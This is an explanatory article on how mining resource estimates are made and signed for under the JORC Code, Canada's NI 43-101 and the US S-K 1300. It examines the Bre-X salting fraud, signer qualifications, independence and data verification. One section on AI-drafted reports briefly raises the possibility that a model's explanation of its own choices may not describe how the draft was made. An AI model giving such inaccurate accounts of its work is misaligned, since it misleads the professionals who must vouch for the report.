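# Named Professional Sign-off in Mining as a Model for AI-Assisted Technical Reports

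## How a mineral deposit is measured, reported and signed for

Mining companies estimate how much metal a deposit holds from a small number of rock samples, and they use the estimate to raise money. In Australia, Canada, the United States and most other large mining markets, stock-market rules let a company publish such an estimate only if a named person with professional standing and relevant experience takes responsibility for the work behind it. This arrangement is a sign-off regime, and the person is the signer. The signer is called a Competent Person in Australia and a Qualified Person in Canada and the United States. The signer answers for the technical report, which sets out the data, methods and conclusions behind the company's public statements about a project.

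### From drill core to ounces

In this invented example, a gold deposit is a steep sheet of quartz 400 metres long, 200 metres deep and 10 metres thick. A company drills 32 holes through it on a 50-metre grid. Each hole yields 10 metres of gold-bearing core, a cylinder of rock about six centimetres across. A geologist logs the core by recording the rock type, veins and fractures metre by metre. Technicians then saw it lengthwise, bag half of each metre as a sample, and keep the other half for any later checks.

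Each sample weighs about four kilograms when it reaches the laboratory. Staff crush it to powder, take perhaps 50 grams and measure the gold in it, which is called an assay. To test the laboratory, the company slips quality control samples in among the real ones: blanks that contain no gold, standards of known grade, and duplicates. The deposit yields 320 real samples, so the laboratory measures 16 kilograms of its rock, which the company will use to describe more than two million tonnes.

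The assays go into a database with the logs and the position and angle of every hole. A geologist uses the database to build a geological model, a three-dimensional shape that joins the gold-bearing stretches from one hole to the next. Joining them requires interpretation because there are no samples from the rock between the holes. Two stretches of quartz 50 metres apart may belong to one vein or to two short ones with barren rock between them.

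An estimator next divides the shape into blocks and gives each block a grade, usually a weighted average of the samples around it:

block grade = w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + …, where each g is a sample's grade and the weights w add up to 1.

Suppose a block lies 20 metres from a sample of 5 grams per tonne and 40 metres from a sample of 2 grams per tonne, with no others in range. If the estimator weights the samples by the inverse square of distance, the weights are 0.8 and 0.2, and the block's estimated grade is 4.4 grams per tonne. If the estimator uses the plain inverse of distance, which is also a valid choice, the weights are two thirds and one third, and the estimate is 4.0. More elaborate methods derive the weights from how quickly grades change across the deposit, but the estimator still chooses which samples to use and how to treat unusually high ones.

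The total is found by multiplication. The sheet has a volume of 800,000 cubic metres, which at 2.7 tonnes per cubic metre is 2.16 million tonnes. If the blocks average 3 grams per tonne, the deposit holds 6.48 million grams of gold, or about 208,000 troy ounces at 31.1 grams each. Errors multiply too. If the sheet were actually 8 metres thick and the grade 2.5 grams per tonne, the deposit would hold about 139,000 ounces, a third less, though each misjudgement would look modest on its own.

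The Joint Ore Reserves Committee, which writes the Australasian code, tells signers to round accordingly, usually to two significant figures (JORC, 2012). A result of 10,863,000 tonnes at 8.23 per cent should appear as 11 million tonnes at 8.2 per cent, and the company should always call it an estimate, not a calculation. The estimate for the invented deposit is therefore 210,000 ounces.

### Resources and reserves

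Those ounces are a mineral resource if they have reasonable prospects of being mined at a profit one day. Under JORC, this means "more likely than not". The signer then sorts the resource into three categories by how well the evidence supports the assumption that the gold continues between the drill holes.

| Resource category | Evidence that the mineralisation continues between samples | What it can become |
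|---|---|---|
| Inferred | Enough to imply it, not to verify it | No reserve of any kind |
| Indicated | Enough to assume it | Probable reserve |
| Measured | Enough to confirm it | Proved reserve, or probable if other doubts remain |

A good deal of money depends on the difference between "imply", "assume" and "confirm", but JORC sets no drill spacing or error margin to distinguish them. The committee calls classification "a matter for skilled judgement" and leaves it to the signer.

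A mineral reserve (an ore reserve in Australia) is the part of the resource that studies show the company can mine economically. Engineers determine it by applying what the codes call modifying factors, such as mining method, processing, infrastructure, metal prices, law and environmental limits. Suppose the signer classes 60 per cent of the invented deposit as indicated and the rest as inferred. The reserve excludes the inferred part. A mine plan shows that the company can extract 90 per cent of what remains, with 15 per cent of waste rock mixed in. The reserve is then about 1.3 million tonnes at 2.6 grams per tonne, or roughly 110,000 ounces, about half the resource figure. JORC requires percentages like these to come from an actual mine design rather than rules of thumb.

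Finally, the company publishes the estimate. Under the JORC Code, the first estimate for a significant project comes with a checklist covering everything from sampling technique to estimation and, for a reserve, the mining assumptions. The signer must address each relevant item or explain why not. Canadian companies file the full technical report. Any errors made at the core shed carry through to the published estimate. The Canadian Securities Administrators' *Proposed Repeal and Replacement of National Instrument 43-101* (2025) describes resource estimates as the foundation for all later engineering studies and economic analysis.

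### Why investors need someone to vouch for the figures

An outside investor has almost no way to test any of this. The mining company, which gains from a high estimate, keeps the core and the assay data and controls access to the property. Hiring an expert may not help. Canadian rules have required companies that own only a royalty on a mine to file their own technical reports. The Canadian Securities Administrators now propose to drop that requirement because a royalty holder's Qualified Person usually cannot see the owner's data, inspect the site or verify anything. If a company with a contractual stake in the mine and a geologist on its payroll cannot check the figures, a shareholder can't either.

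The codes make someone who has seen the data answerable for it. *JORC Competent Person* (Waltho, Stoker and Ténière, 2022), a review for Australia's two professional institutes in the field, describes a signer who judges the quality of the data and insists on changes where necessary. A fairly small group of 654 people signed for the 2,980 reports that companies on the Australian exchange issued under the JORC Code in 2021. Nine in ten of those reports were on exploration results. The company's board remains legally responsible for what the company publishes.

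People often take the signature to mean more than it does under the rules. In *Proposed Revisions to National Instrument 43-101* (2025), Victoria Yehl, who manages mining regulation at the British Columbia Securities Commission, lists as a common misconception the belief that the Canadian rule certifies a mineral project. The rule governs only how a company discloses information about one. JORC likewise warns that "JORC compliant" describes the manner of reporting, not the estimate. The warning has had limited effect. ASIC, the Australian regulator, noted in its *Corporate Finance Update* that a growing number of documents advertise "JORC compliant Mineral Resources".

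### Where the codes came from

On 1 October 1969 a small Australian company, Poseidon NL, told the Adelaide stock exchange that a drill hole at Windarra in Western Australia had cut 40 feet of rock grading 3.56 per cent nickel. Its consulting geologists put the zone at 1,000 feet long and at least 65 feet wide. Poseidon's shares rose from about a dollar to $280 within five months, then fell sharply from March 1970. Waltho and colleagues point out in their history of the episode that Poseidon's nickel was real. But the company reported it poorly, and some of the companies that rose alongside it reported drill results and ore reserves fraudulently.

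A Senate committee found that Poseidon's consulting geologists had traded shares in companies they advised. One witness told the senators that no code of ethics bound geologists outside the Institute of Mining and Metallurgy. He was a member himself, but the senators found no sign that the Institute had concerned itself with such conduct.

By then the industry had started work on its own remedy. The Institute and the mining companies' council formed a joint committee in 1971, and its first report, in 1972, introduced the Competent Person, a member of the Institute with at least five years' experience in the kind of work he was reporting on. The committee held that the board alone was responsible for statements about ore and should not be compelled to attach signed documents. The stock exchanges went further. From March 1973 their listing rules required any report on a company's ore to be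 based on information compiled by such a member or the member's firm, and the report or an accompanying statement had to say so. The first JORC Code followed in 1989, and the Australian exchange promptly made compliance mandatory. According to Waltho and colleagues, the Code appealed to the exchange partly because it made someone responsible for the figures whom a professional body could discipline.

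Canada followed in 2001 with National Instrument 43-101, four years after the collapse of Bre-X, a company that had reported a vast gold deposit in Indonesia that did not exist. Unlike the JORC Code, which is a professional code that exchanges have adopted, the Canadian instrument is securities law, although an industry institute, the CIM, writes its definitions of resources and reserves. By Yehl's count, companies filed 86 technical reports in the first year, 1,531 in 2011 and 546 in 2024.

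The United States was late to adopt this system. *Modernization of Property Disclosures for Mining Registrants* (2018), issued by the US securities regulator, the SEC, created the rule known as S-K 1300, which mining companies had to follow from their first financial year starting in 2021. The SEC's draft capped the metal price in an estimate at the average of the previous 24 months. Mining companies objected that everywhere else signers could choose any price they could justify, typically a forecast. The SEC dropped the cap but required signers to explain their choice. As in many other parts of the sign-off regime, investors got one person's reasoned judgement instead of a limit that anyone could have checked against a price chart.

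These rules are similar because national bodies have worked since 1994 to align their definitions through CRIRSCO, the Committee for Mineral Reserves International Reporting Standards. Exchanges in countries with CRIRSCO-type codes account for 81 per cent of the value of the world's minerals companies, according to Waltho and colleagues.

Both older codes are under revision. In March 2026, JORC (2026) was still finalising a new edition, with a stock-exchange consultation and a transition period to follow, so the 2012 edition still applied. Canadian regulators published their proposed replacement in June 2025. A timeline from the Mining and Metallurgical Society of America (MMSA, 2025) puts the final version in 2026 or 2027. The current instrument remains in place until the new one takes effect, according to CIM's *National Instrument 43-101*.

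### Where AI enters the chain

Estimators have used software for decades to calculate the grades of thousands of blocks. Machine-learning models can now do work at nearly every step. They can label rock types from photographs of core, flag a drill hole with impossible coordinates or an assay entered twice, draw the boundary of the vein, estimate the grades inside it, and write the text of the report. *Legal Frontiers In Mining And AI* (2025), a survey of the Canadian industry by the law firm McMillan LLP, describes models that predict the nature of a deposit from geological and geophysical data, and others that combine such output with analysis of whether extraction would be profitable. As of June 2025, Canadian securities regulators had issued no formal guidance on how AI affects mineral disclosure.

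An AI-assisted report is a technical report in which a model produced part of the analysis or the text. The term covers two different situations.

In one case, a model performs a single calculation, such as estimating the block grades. The signer knows the model's inputs and outputs, and can withhold five of the 32 holes, run the model on the rest, and compare its predictions with the assays from the withheld holes. Geologists have long tested ordinary estimation software this way, and the test works tolerably well even if nobody understands how the model works internally.

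When a model drafts the whole analysis, the signer receives a report in which the choices have already been made. For example, the model might have joined two stretches of quartz into one vein, removed three high assays from the data, and classified the western half of the deposit as indicated and the eastern half as inferred, with a fluent justification for each decision. The signer can test the grades by withholding a few drill holes, but that won't show whether the classification is fair or the metal price sensible, and the signer has to notice a choice before testing it. The codes allow signers to take responsibility for other people's work, and JORC expects them to satisfy themselves that it is acceptable. But a signer can ask a colleague why the three assays were removed, and the colleague often has a professional membership to lose. A model will also produce an answer, but with less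 assurance that it describes how the draft was made.

A named person's signature is meant to certify a technical report that people drafted. Whether it can also certify one that a model drafted depends on what signing achieves. Requiring a signature can provide someone to blame without getting that person to check the report, and a signer who checks carefully can still approve a wrong number.

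## The Bre-X fraud and what the experts' names did not cover

Canada's present rule grew out of a fraud in which reputable firms tested samples, calculated the amount of gold and promoted a deposit that did not exist. Much of their work would have been sound if the samples had been genuine, but it all relied on the same bags of crushed rock, to which someone had added gold.

David Walsh, a former stockbroker, ran Bre-X Minerals, a Calgary exploration company with five employees. In 1993 he paid $80,000 for the mineral rights to 475,000 acres near Busang, in the Indonesian part of Borneo. The fullest chronology of what followed is in *McNamara v. Bre-X Minerals Ltd* (Folsom, 2001), a US federal judge's ruling on whether a shareholders' suit could go ahead. A judge at that stage must assume that the facts the plaintiffs allege are true, so the ruling's account of who knew what is allegation,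 though it often quotes the companies' own letters and press releases.

### How the gold got into the samples

Salting, an old trick, means adding gold to a sample before the laboratory measures it. It takes very little gold. *Bre-X's credibility undermined as suspicions mount* (1997), from the Canadian mining trade newspaper The Northern Miner, gives the quantities. Bre-X's samples weighed about 13 kilograms each, and 32.5 milligrams of gold would make one assay at 2.5 grams per tonne. One troy ounce would salt about 950 samples, and ten ounces more than 9,000. Small-scale miners on Borneo's rivers sold gold for cash.

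It is difficult to salt solid core but easy to stir gold dust into crushed rock. Bre-X kept a 10-centimetre piece of each metre of core, instead of the usual half, and crushed the rest at the site. The crushed samples went down the river to a warehouse in Samarinda, where they often sat for weeks or months before a truck took them to Indo Assay, an independent laboratory in Balikpapan. Strathcona Mineral Services, the consultancy that later audited the project, thought the salting probably happened in Samarinda, but nobody has established who did it.

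Crushing nearly all the core also removed the best evidence against the fraud, because no untouched half was left to assay if an interval looked suspicious. One justification for crushing it was that coarse gold requires large samples, but The Northern Miner pointed out that half of a two-metre length of core still weighs about 7 kilograms, enough for nine of the 750-gram portions that the laboratory tested. The other was that the core was delicate and cutting would make gold fall out, but drilling shakes the rock far more than a saw does.

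The salter put rounded gold in Bre-X's bags, a mistake that was visible under a microscope. Gold in hard rock of the kind Bre-X described is usually fine and wiry, while gold from a riverbed is coarser and rounded from wear. Laboratories also got erratic results when they repeated an assay, but real ore can give erratic results too. A small sample may contain only three or four grains of gold, so one grain more or less changes the result noticeably.

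### Seventy-one million ounces, then none

In September 1994 John Felderhof, Bre-X's senior geologist, said he was confident of a deposit that would have held 3 to 6 million ounces of gold. From October 1995 the company could attach an outside name to its figures because Kilborn, a Canadian engineering group, calculated the resource.

| Date of estimate | Gold resource that Bre-X reported (million ounces) |
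|---|---|
| 17 October 1995 | More than 2.75, in one zone |
| 20 February 1996 | Nearly 15 |
| 17 April 1996 | 24.87 |
| 20 June 1996 | 39.15 |
| 22 July 1996 | 46.92 |
| Last estimate before the collapse | About 71 (889 million tonnes at 2.5 grams per tonne) |

By February 1997, according to the shareholders' complaint, the company was talking about 200 million ounces of gold. The largest known gold deposit at the time, the Grasberg mine in Indonesia, held 51 million.

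In May 1995 Bre-X engaged underwriters to sell its shares at C$3.75. A year later it split each share into ten, and on 28 May 1996 the new shares reached C$26.10, about seventy times the earlier price after adjusting for the split. At its peak the company was worth about C$6 billion.

Bre-X was too small to build a mine without a partner, and a partner would want to drill. During months of negotiation, Bre-X had refused to let Barrick Gold, a large Canadian producer, drill. Freeport-McMoRan, which ran Grasberg, got access in early 1997. Its geologists noticed problems before drilling. Bre-X, the laboratory and Kilborn each had a database with a different number of samples, and repeat assays of the crushed rock varied so much that Freeport considered them unusable.

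Freeport then drilled twin holes, which started beside Bre-X's holes and followed the same direction. The first four began about 1.5 metres away. Where Bre-X had reported 1.3 to 5.7 grams per tonne, Freeport's seven holes averaged 0.06 grams per tonne or less. Freeport used both the standard assay and Bre-X's preferred cyanide method, and the results agreed. On 19 March 1997 Michael de Guzman, the Bre-X geologist who managed the project, fell to his death from a helicopter on the way to the site.

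Bre-X hired Strathcona for an audit. At their first meeting, on the day de Guzman died, a Bre-X representative asked Strathcona's head, Graham Farquharson, whether someone could have tampered with the samples. According to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Bre-X Collapses*, he replied that it was most unlikely, given how many samples there were. But on 26 March Bre-X disclosed that Strathcona now saw a strong possibility that invalid samples had inflated the estimate. Strathcona drilled six twin holes of its own, chose 175 core samples from the places where Bre-X's results indicated the most gold, and sent them to three laboratories. The highest result was 0.3 grams per tonne. The Northern Miner's *Falsification and misrepresentation taint Bre-X* reported that in early May Strathcona concluded that someone had falsified many thousands of samples and that the zone had virtually no prospect of becoming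 a mine.

A thousand shares were worth about C$15,500 before Freeport's results reached the market, C$2,500 at the close on 27 March and C$85 at the close on 6 May. Three public pension managers in Ontario and Quebec together lost about C$215 million.

### What each expert checked

Only Bre-X's own geologists controlled every step from the drill to the laboratory. Felderhof helped design the whole-core procedure and argued for keeping it when a director raised the matter. He had also co-written a paper that described much of Busang's gold as microscopic particles inside other minerals. The company's later tests found grains of 0.1 to 0.4 millimetres, perhaps ten times the size that description suggests. If Felderhof was honest, he trusted his site staff to send the laboratory what came out of the ground, and he didn't follow up a contradiction between two sets of results he knew well.

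Indo Assay measured the gold in the powder it received. Strathcona found the laboratory's work to be of a good standard and cleared it of misconduct. Other laboratories had confirmed Indo Assay's results on duplicates, but those duplicates came from the same crushed rock. Quality control samples detect careless laboratory work, but Indo Assay's work was accurate, which made the false grades more convincing.

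The metallurgists came closer to the truth. Normet, an Australian firm, studied how a mine might extract the gold. It reported that the particles were "mostly rounded with beaded outlines" and that simple gravity equipment recovered 91 per cent of them, which is unusual for hard rock. A Freeport geologist later called this the best description of river gold ever written. Normet had described the gold correctly but had not asked how river gold got into a hard-rock deposit, a question outside its brief.

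Kilborn's contract of 12 October 1995 covered site inspections, resource calculations and mining studies, but not drilling, assaying or supervising the drill crews. Kilborn took hole positions and assays from Bre-X and used standard statistical methods to estimate the grade between the holes. One of its engineers spent several days at the sample store and the site in the spring of 1996 and reported that the facilities were clean, orderly and well supervised. De Guzman supplied the list of samples available for testing. According to *R. vs. Felderhof*, a later commentary in The Northern Miner, Kilborn had copied Bre-X's numbers into its spreadsheets without independently verifying them.

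According to the shareholders' complaint, Kilborn's study of March 1996 recorded that crushing whole core was not industry practice, that repeat assays gave differing results and that Kilborn wanted more confidence in the results. Bre-X left these points out of its publicity. That month, when the *Financial Post* quoted outside experts who doubted the assay method, Felderhof replied in a press release that "internationally recognized Kilborn Engineering" had found the assays too low, by as much as 12.9 per cent. In a report to shareholders later that year, Bre-X described its 46.9 million ounces as "independently verified" by Kilborn. Folsom observed that this implied independent sampling and assaying, although Kilborn had used Bre-X's assays. Kilborn corrected the impression in March 1997, after Freeport's results, by announcing that its calculations depended on the validity of the samples.

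Stock analysts visited Busang, toured the sample facilities and studied the drill results, then predicted even more gold than Bre-X did. Nesbitt Burns, a Canadian broker, estimated 62 million ounces in June 1996, when the company's figure was 39 million. An analyst at the investment bank J.P. Morgan called 150 million "a conservative guess". The analysts could see that the camp was well run and that drilling was going on, but they relied on Bre-X for the grades.

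According to the plaintiffs, the bank's mining engineer was more sceptical. After a visit in August 1996, he concluded that the sampling and statistics were non-standard and possibly inaccurate. He recommended that another consultancy, MRDI, recalculate the estimate, and Bre-X gave MRDI the same drill data. MRDI reported in December that Kilborn's models were not good enough for outside lenders. Folsom noted that criticism of the models would not have warned of salting. The engineer was the one expert who acted on his doubts, but he recommended a recalculation when he needed new drilling.

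The Toronto Stock Exchange, where Bre-X began trading in April 1996, oversaw what the company disclosed and when. In March 1997 it made Bre-X publish Freeport's results and refused to keep trading halted, though Walsh pleaded for more time. But the exchange had little basis for judging the fieldwork. A task force later found that Canada had few regulatory standards for exploration companies' fieldwork, according to The Northern Miner's *Twenty (plus) questions for the TSE/OSC Task Force*.

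Each firm took reassurance from the others' silence. An analyst could point to Kilborn, Kilborn to the laboratory, and the laboratory to duplicates that matched. With so many experts involved, the results seemed to have been checked independently many times, but hardly any of the experts had taken a sample from the ground.

### What Canadian policy already required

Signed expert reports existed in Canada before the fraud. Provincial regulators had a guide for people writing mining reports, the Canadian Securities Administrators' *National Policy No. 2-A*, which required at least three years' practical experience but allowed exceptions. If the company was raising money to spend on the property, the author had to be independent of the company and own none of its shares. Authors with a professional affiliation had to use their seal. Authors were to inspect the property wherever reasonable and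 practicable, and to state whether they had taken the samples themselves.

Every report also needed a signed and dated certificate giving the author's qualifications, any financial interest and the date of any personal examination. If there had been no examination, the certificate had to give the source of the information.

The policy covered reports that companies submitted to regulators for a prospectus, the document that offers shares to the public, but Bre-X moved its share price with press releases. Wider coverage alone would not have stopped the fraud, because the policy required authors to identify their sources but not to test the data. A Kilborn engineer who had visited Busang could have signed the certificate in 1996 and truthfully declared that he was qualified, had no stake in Bre-X, had been to the site and had taken the assays from the company. A regulator checking the form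 would have found nothing wrong.

One rule in the policy would have reduced the headline figure. It barred authors from adding inferred material to the better-supported categories or using it in an economic study. In October 1996 Kilborn prepared a mine plan that used 23.03 million ounces of measured and indicated resources, and an alternative that added 34.30 million inferred ounces. The plaintiffs alleged that J.P. Morgan insisted on the larger figure over Kilborn's objection that no lender would accept it. Applying the rule would have removed about 60 per cent of the reported gold, but the remaining 23 million ounces didn't exist either.

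### The Felderhof trial

The police dropped their criminal investigation in 1999. That year the Ontario Securities Commission charged Felderhof with four counts of insider trading, over share sales of C$84 million, and four counts of misleading disclosure. It was the only prosecution to result from the fraud, according to Metro US's *Ex-Bre-X geologist found not guilty*. The trial opened in autumn 2000. Investment Executive's *Ontario court dismisses OSC appeal for new Bre-X trial* reports that after 70 days the prosecution asked for a new judge, alleging serious errors, and argued for one for years without success. On 31 July 2007 Judge Peter Hryn acquitted Felderhof on all eight counts.

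Under Ontario's Securities Act, Felderhof was not guilty of misleading disclosure if he did not know that the statements were false and could not have found out with reasonable diligence. The lawyers argued at length over twenty warning signs that Strathcona had listed at Busang. *From Felderhof With Love*, his open letter after the verdict, quoted the judge as preferring the evidence that no warning signs "were or should have been apparent" to him.

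Hryn gave great weight to the other experts. He named eighteen firms and individuals, including Kilborn, Normet, Indo Assay and J.P. Morgan, and noted that none of these reputable professionals had warned of a problem. He reasoned that if they had missed the fraud, Felderhof could hardly be at fault for missing it too.

The Northern Miner's commentary accepted the acquittal but disputed this reasoning. Many of those eighteen could have told the court little more than that they didn't know. Several had never been in a position to raise concerns. The laboratory's job was to measure gold, and one mineral specialist had studied only the altered rock around it. The newspaper thought the remaining firms had probably fallen short, and that matching their standard did not make Felderhof diligent. In fairness to Felderhof, Freeport and Strathcona had advantages he lacked. Freeport had fresh core to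 compare with the old, and Strathcona had Freeport's results. But Kilborn had Freeport's results too. When Bre-X called Kilborn back to check the assays in the spring of 1997, Kilborn sent crushed core from the same suspect supply to three laboratories. Their results agreed, as honest tests of material from the same supply would.

The reputations of the many respected experts associated with Bre-X had helped sell its shares. A decade later, those reputations also helped the defence, which made it harder to hold anyone responsible.

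Shareholders had little more success in civil court. In 2001 Folsom let US securities claims proceed against two Kilborn companies, J.P. Morgan, Barrick and Nesbitt, but dismissed those against Lehman Brothers and Kilborn's parent, SNC-Lavalin. He had already ruled in *McNamara v. Bre-X Minerals Ltd* (Folsom, 1999) that his court had no jurisdiction over the claims of Canadians who had bought on Canadian exchanges. The Canadian class action ended in 2014 with about C$3.5 million left after legal fees, too little to divide among some 40,000 investors.

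### The task force and National Instrument 43-101

The Toronto exchange and the Ontario Securities Commission set up a Mining Standards Task Force in 1997. Its draft report made 55 recommendations in June 1998, and the final version followed in January 1999. The central proposal was that a Qualified Person should approve all exploration information a listed company released. The Northern Miner's *Key recommendations of the task force* describes this person as a licensed engineer or geoscientist with at least five years' experience, answerable to a professional body that could discipline its members. For resource estimates and initial listings, the person would also have to be independent of the company.

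The idea came from Australia. Kenneth Grace, the task force's technical consultant, said the alternative was a long list of required field procedures, with a regulator closely watching the geologist's work. The task force preferred to rely on professionals. In The Northern Miner's *‘QP’ concept clarified*, Grace insisted that the task force was "not looking for someone to blame" but for help. Many in the industry were less sure, and worried about what a Qualified Person would be liable for.

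Regulators published a first draft of National Instrument 43-101 in July 1998, while the task force was still at work. The instrument replaced the old policy on 1 February 2001. The British Columbia Securities Commission's *Adoption of National Instrument 43-101 Standards of Disclosure for Mineral Projects* (2001) set out the instrument's requirements and described it as consistent with the task force's final report.

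| | National Policy 2-A | National Instrument 43-101 in 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| What it covered | Reports submitted for a prospectus | All public scientific and technical disclosure on a mineral project, written or spoken |
| Experience | Three years, with exceptions | Five years, with experience relevant to the project |
| Professional body | Seal required only if the author had an affiliation | Membership required |
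| Independence | Where the money raised would go into the property | In specified circumstances |
| Resource terms | Definitions from Ontario regulations | Definitions from the industry institute, CIM |

The task force's core proposal became law, along with requirements for experience, a tie to a professional body and, for some reports, independence. Each province was responsible for licensing geoscientists. Ontario's engineering regulator had recently refused to license them, and the province passed a separate Professional Geoscientists Act in 2000.

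Under the new rule, a company could no longer announce millions of ounces in a press release without a qualified professional behind the figure. These changes alone probably would not have caught Bre-X, because the company already employed experienced geologists and Kilborn was already an outside firm. The signer's duty under today's rule to inspect the site and verify the data is a more relevant reform for Busang.

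### A correct calculation from false samples

If someone has added gold to the samples, the formula for a block's grade becomes:

estimated block grade = w₁(g₁ + s₁) + w₂(g₂ + s₂) + …

Here g is the gold that was in the rock, s is the gold that the salter added, and the weights w are unchanged. The laboratory reports only the sum of g and s. In the invented deposit, the block had samples of 5 and 2 grams per tonne and an estimate of 4.4. If the rock contained only 0.05 and 0.02 grams per tonne, the true average is 0.044, and the estimate is 100 times that even though the calculation contains no error.

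A second engineer who repeats the work will also get 4.4, and a second laboratory will confirm the 5 and the 2 if its portion comes from the same salted bag. The estimate can even pass the test of withholding some holes if the salting was consistent, as it apparently was at Busang. Business Standard's *Jungle Hideaway For Salting Operation* reports that Strathcona found the people responsible knew the geology well enough to add amounts that fitted it.

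To separate g from s, someone has to take a new sample and keep it away from the company until the laboratory has measured it. Freeport did this with seven holes. Kilborn had vouched for a calculation, on the condition that the samples were genuine. Investors could take Bre-X's phrase "independently verified" to mean that Kilborn had vouched for the samples too.

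## Who may sign and what they must check and declare

Busang's laboratory, engineers and analysts passed on false grades partly because none of them had a duty to go and collect a sample. The JORC Code, Canada's National Instrument 43-101 and the US rule S-K 1300 now put duties on a named person who is in a position to do so. They have largely similar rules on who may sign. They differ more on what the signer must do beforehand, and none requires the signer to take a sample.

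### Membership and experience

Under the JORC Code, a signer must belong to AusIMM (the Australasian Institute of Mining and Metallurgy), the Australian Institute of Geoscientists, or a foreign body on an approved list. JORC's *Competent Persons* lists 26 such foreign bodies, including Ontario's engineering regulator and Chile's mining commission. A body qualifies only if it can suspend or expel members for conduct anywhere in the world, so a geologist who signs for a mine in Indonesia can lose a membership held in Johannesburg. When one of these bodies upholds a complaint under the Code, it must report the finding to JORC's chair, who asks for such findings once a year.

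Canada and the United States also tie eligibility to a professional body with disciplinary powers. Canada further requires the signer to be an engineer or geoscientist with a relevant degree or equivalent accreditation.

All three require five years' experience but differ on what kind. In Canada, the five years can be any mix of exploration, mine operation and project assessment, and the signer also needs experience relevant to the project, with no minimum length. JORC and the US rule require five years' experience with the type of deposit and in the activity the person is signing for, so someone who has only explored for gold can sign for drill results but not for a resource estimate.

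The word "relevant" is hard to interpret. Under JORC's guidance, experience with other patchy vein deposits, such as tin, may count for vein gold, but experience with massive base-metal deposits may not. Someone who has spent 20 years estimating various hard-rock deposits may not need five years on porphyry copper deposits, which are large and low-grade, before signing for one. These examples are sensible, but they don't settle most cases.

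Nobody examines signers against this standard before they sign. In Australia, signers assess themselves for each project. Under the Code, they must be satisfied that they could face their peers and show competence in that commodity and type of deposit. If in doubt, they should consult experienced colleagues or decline the work. AusIMM accredits some members as Chartered Professionals, but JORC warns that this process does not assess the criteria for signing. Canadian signers declare their own qualifications in a certificate. Under the US rule, the mining company must determine that its signer qualifies, according to the official online text, eCFR's *Qualified person, technical report summary, and technical studies*.

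An outsider can quickly check whether a signer belongs to a professional body, but can hardly tell whether seven years of work on tin veins qualifies that person to assess a gold deposit. The signer and the company make that judgment, and usually both want the report published.

### Independence and the signer with a 9 per cent stake

A signer may be an employee of the company whose figures they sign. JORC requires the company to state whether the signer is a full-time employee, name the signer's employer if not, and disclose any relationship that could create a conflict of interest. A signer with a conflict may still sign. However, a company that publishes the value of a parcel of diamonds needs an independent valuation.

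US signers need not be independent either, as SAMCODE, South Africa's reporting-code organisation, points out in a presentation on the rule. The company's filing must state whether the signer is an employee. If not, it must disclose any affiliation the signer has with the company or with anyone else who holds an ownership or royalty interest in the property.

Canada requires the signer to be independent of the company only for certain reports. These are the reports due when a company first enters the public market, when it first publishes a resource, reserve or economic study for an important property, and when its total resources or reserves change by 100 per cent or more. Established producers are exempt. A signer is not independent if a reasonable person who knew all the facts would think that anything could interfere with the signer's judgement. The regulators' guidance gives owning the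 company's shares as an example.

*Code reform gives competent person vital role*, a Mining Monthly article written soon after the 2012 JORC Code became mandatory, describes a case that shows the weakness of relying on disclosure. A Competent Person signed a scoping study, an early look at whether a mine would pay, for a project on which he was technical director. He had been a director of the company until four weeks before, and he still owned 9 per cent of its shares. The study mentioned neither the directorship nor the shareholding, which the company's annual accounts later confirmed. The article doesn't name him or the company. A Canadian company publishing its first such study on an important property would have needed somebody else to sign.

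An independent signer may know the deposit less well, though. An employee may have looked at the core for years, while an outside consultant may get two days at the site and a copy of the database. The man with 9 per cent had a motive to be optimistic. An independence rule would have dealt with that motive, but it would not have helped an outside firm like Kilborn, which knew only what the company gave it.

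### What the signature declares

A JORC signer signs the documentation behind the estimate and must have prepared it or directed its preparation. The company then needs the signer's written consent to "the form and context" in which it publishes the results, which is a useful protection against misleading publicity. Under such a rule, Bre-X would have needed a signer at Kilborn to agree to the wording before it called its estimate "independently verified" by the firm.

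The protection weakens once the company has published the estimate. The company can then repeat it in later presentations without asking the signer again, if it cites the original report and confirms that it knows of no new information that materially affects the estimate. The company makes that judgement itself. Annual resource and reserve statements still need new consent from the signer.

On JORC's short recommended consent form, the signer confirms that they have read the Code, have the required experience and membership, have reviewed the report, and have told the company about any conflicts of interest. They also confirm that the report fairly reflects their own documentation. JORC encourages signers to have a fellow member of a professional society witness the form. The form includes no statement about whether the signer visited the site or tested the data, so a signer could truthfully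 confirm every item for an estimate based on salted samples.

Canada's certificate requires more. Each signer gives the date and length of their latest visit to the property, the numbered items of the report they are responsible for, any earlier involvement with the property, and whether they are independent. They also declare that, to the best of their knowledge, their part contains all the technical information needed to keep the report from being misleading. Readers can therefore see whether the person who estimated the resource visited the site, and for how long.

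In the United States, the signer signs and dates a technical report summary. The company needs the signer's written consent to use their name or to quote or summarise their work. It must file that consent publicly when it registers shares for sale, but for its regular reports it only has to keep it in its records.

### A code for reporting

The JORC Code governs how estimates are reported, not how they are made, so a signer could use either weighting formula for the invented gold deposit as long as the report describes the method. The checklist that comes with a first estimate covers the effect of other geological interpretations and, where appropriate, the estimate's accuracy. The signer must disclose anything that could affect how the public values the deposit.

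A poor method can therefore satisfy the reporting rules if it is fully described. The argument for leaving methods open is that deposits differ too much for one formula. A drill spacing that is closer than necessary for a coal seam may be far too wide for patchy gold, and a signer with the right experience should know the difference. But this relies heavily on signers' judgment of their own experience.

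The US rule requires cost estimates to be accurate to within about 50 per cent if the earliest type of study includes them, 25 per cent in a preliminary feasibility study and 15 per cent in a full one. The rule's text in the eCFR sets no such margin for the deposit's grade or tonnage, which is where Bre-X's estimates were wrong.

Full description also tends to become routine. Mining Monthly noticed that companies' checklist answers had already begun to share phrases, and took this as a sign that the answers were not written for the specific project.

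### Personal inspection and data verification

Only Canada requires a site visit. At least one signer of a Canadian technical report must have made a current personal inspection of the property. The existing instrument allows a delay for early-stage exploration properties when seasonal weather prevents a useful visit. The company can then file the report, disclose that nobody has inspected the property, and file again after someone has. Under JORC's checklist, signers comment on any visits they made or explain why they made none. The US rule also accepts an explanation for not visiting.

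The Canadian instrument defines data verification as confirming that data come from proper procedures, match the original source and are suitable for use. Canadian and US reports must both describe the steps the signer took to verify the data, any limits on those steps or failure to take them, and the signer's opinion on whether the data are adequate. JORC covers similar matters across its checklist, including data entry, sample security, twinned holes and checks of the best drill results. Other employees of the company may check those results.

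| | JORC Code (2012) | National Instrument 43-101 | S-K 1300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides that the signer qualifies | The signer | The signer, by certificate | The mining company |
| Independence | Disclosure of conflicts | Compulsory for certain reports | Disclosure of employment and affiliation |
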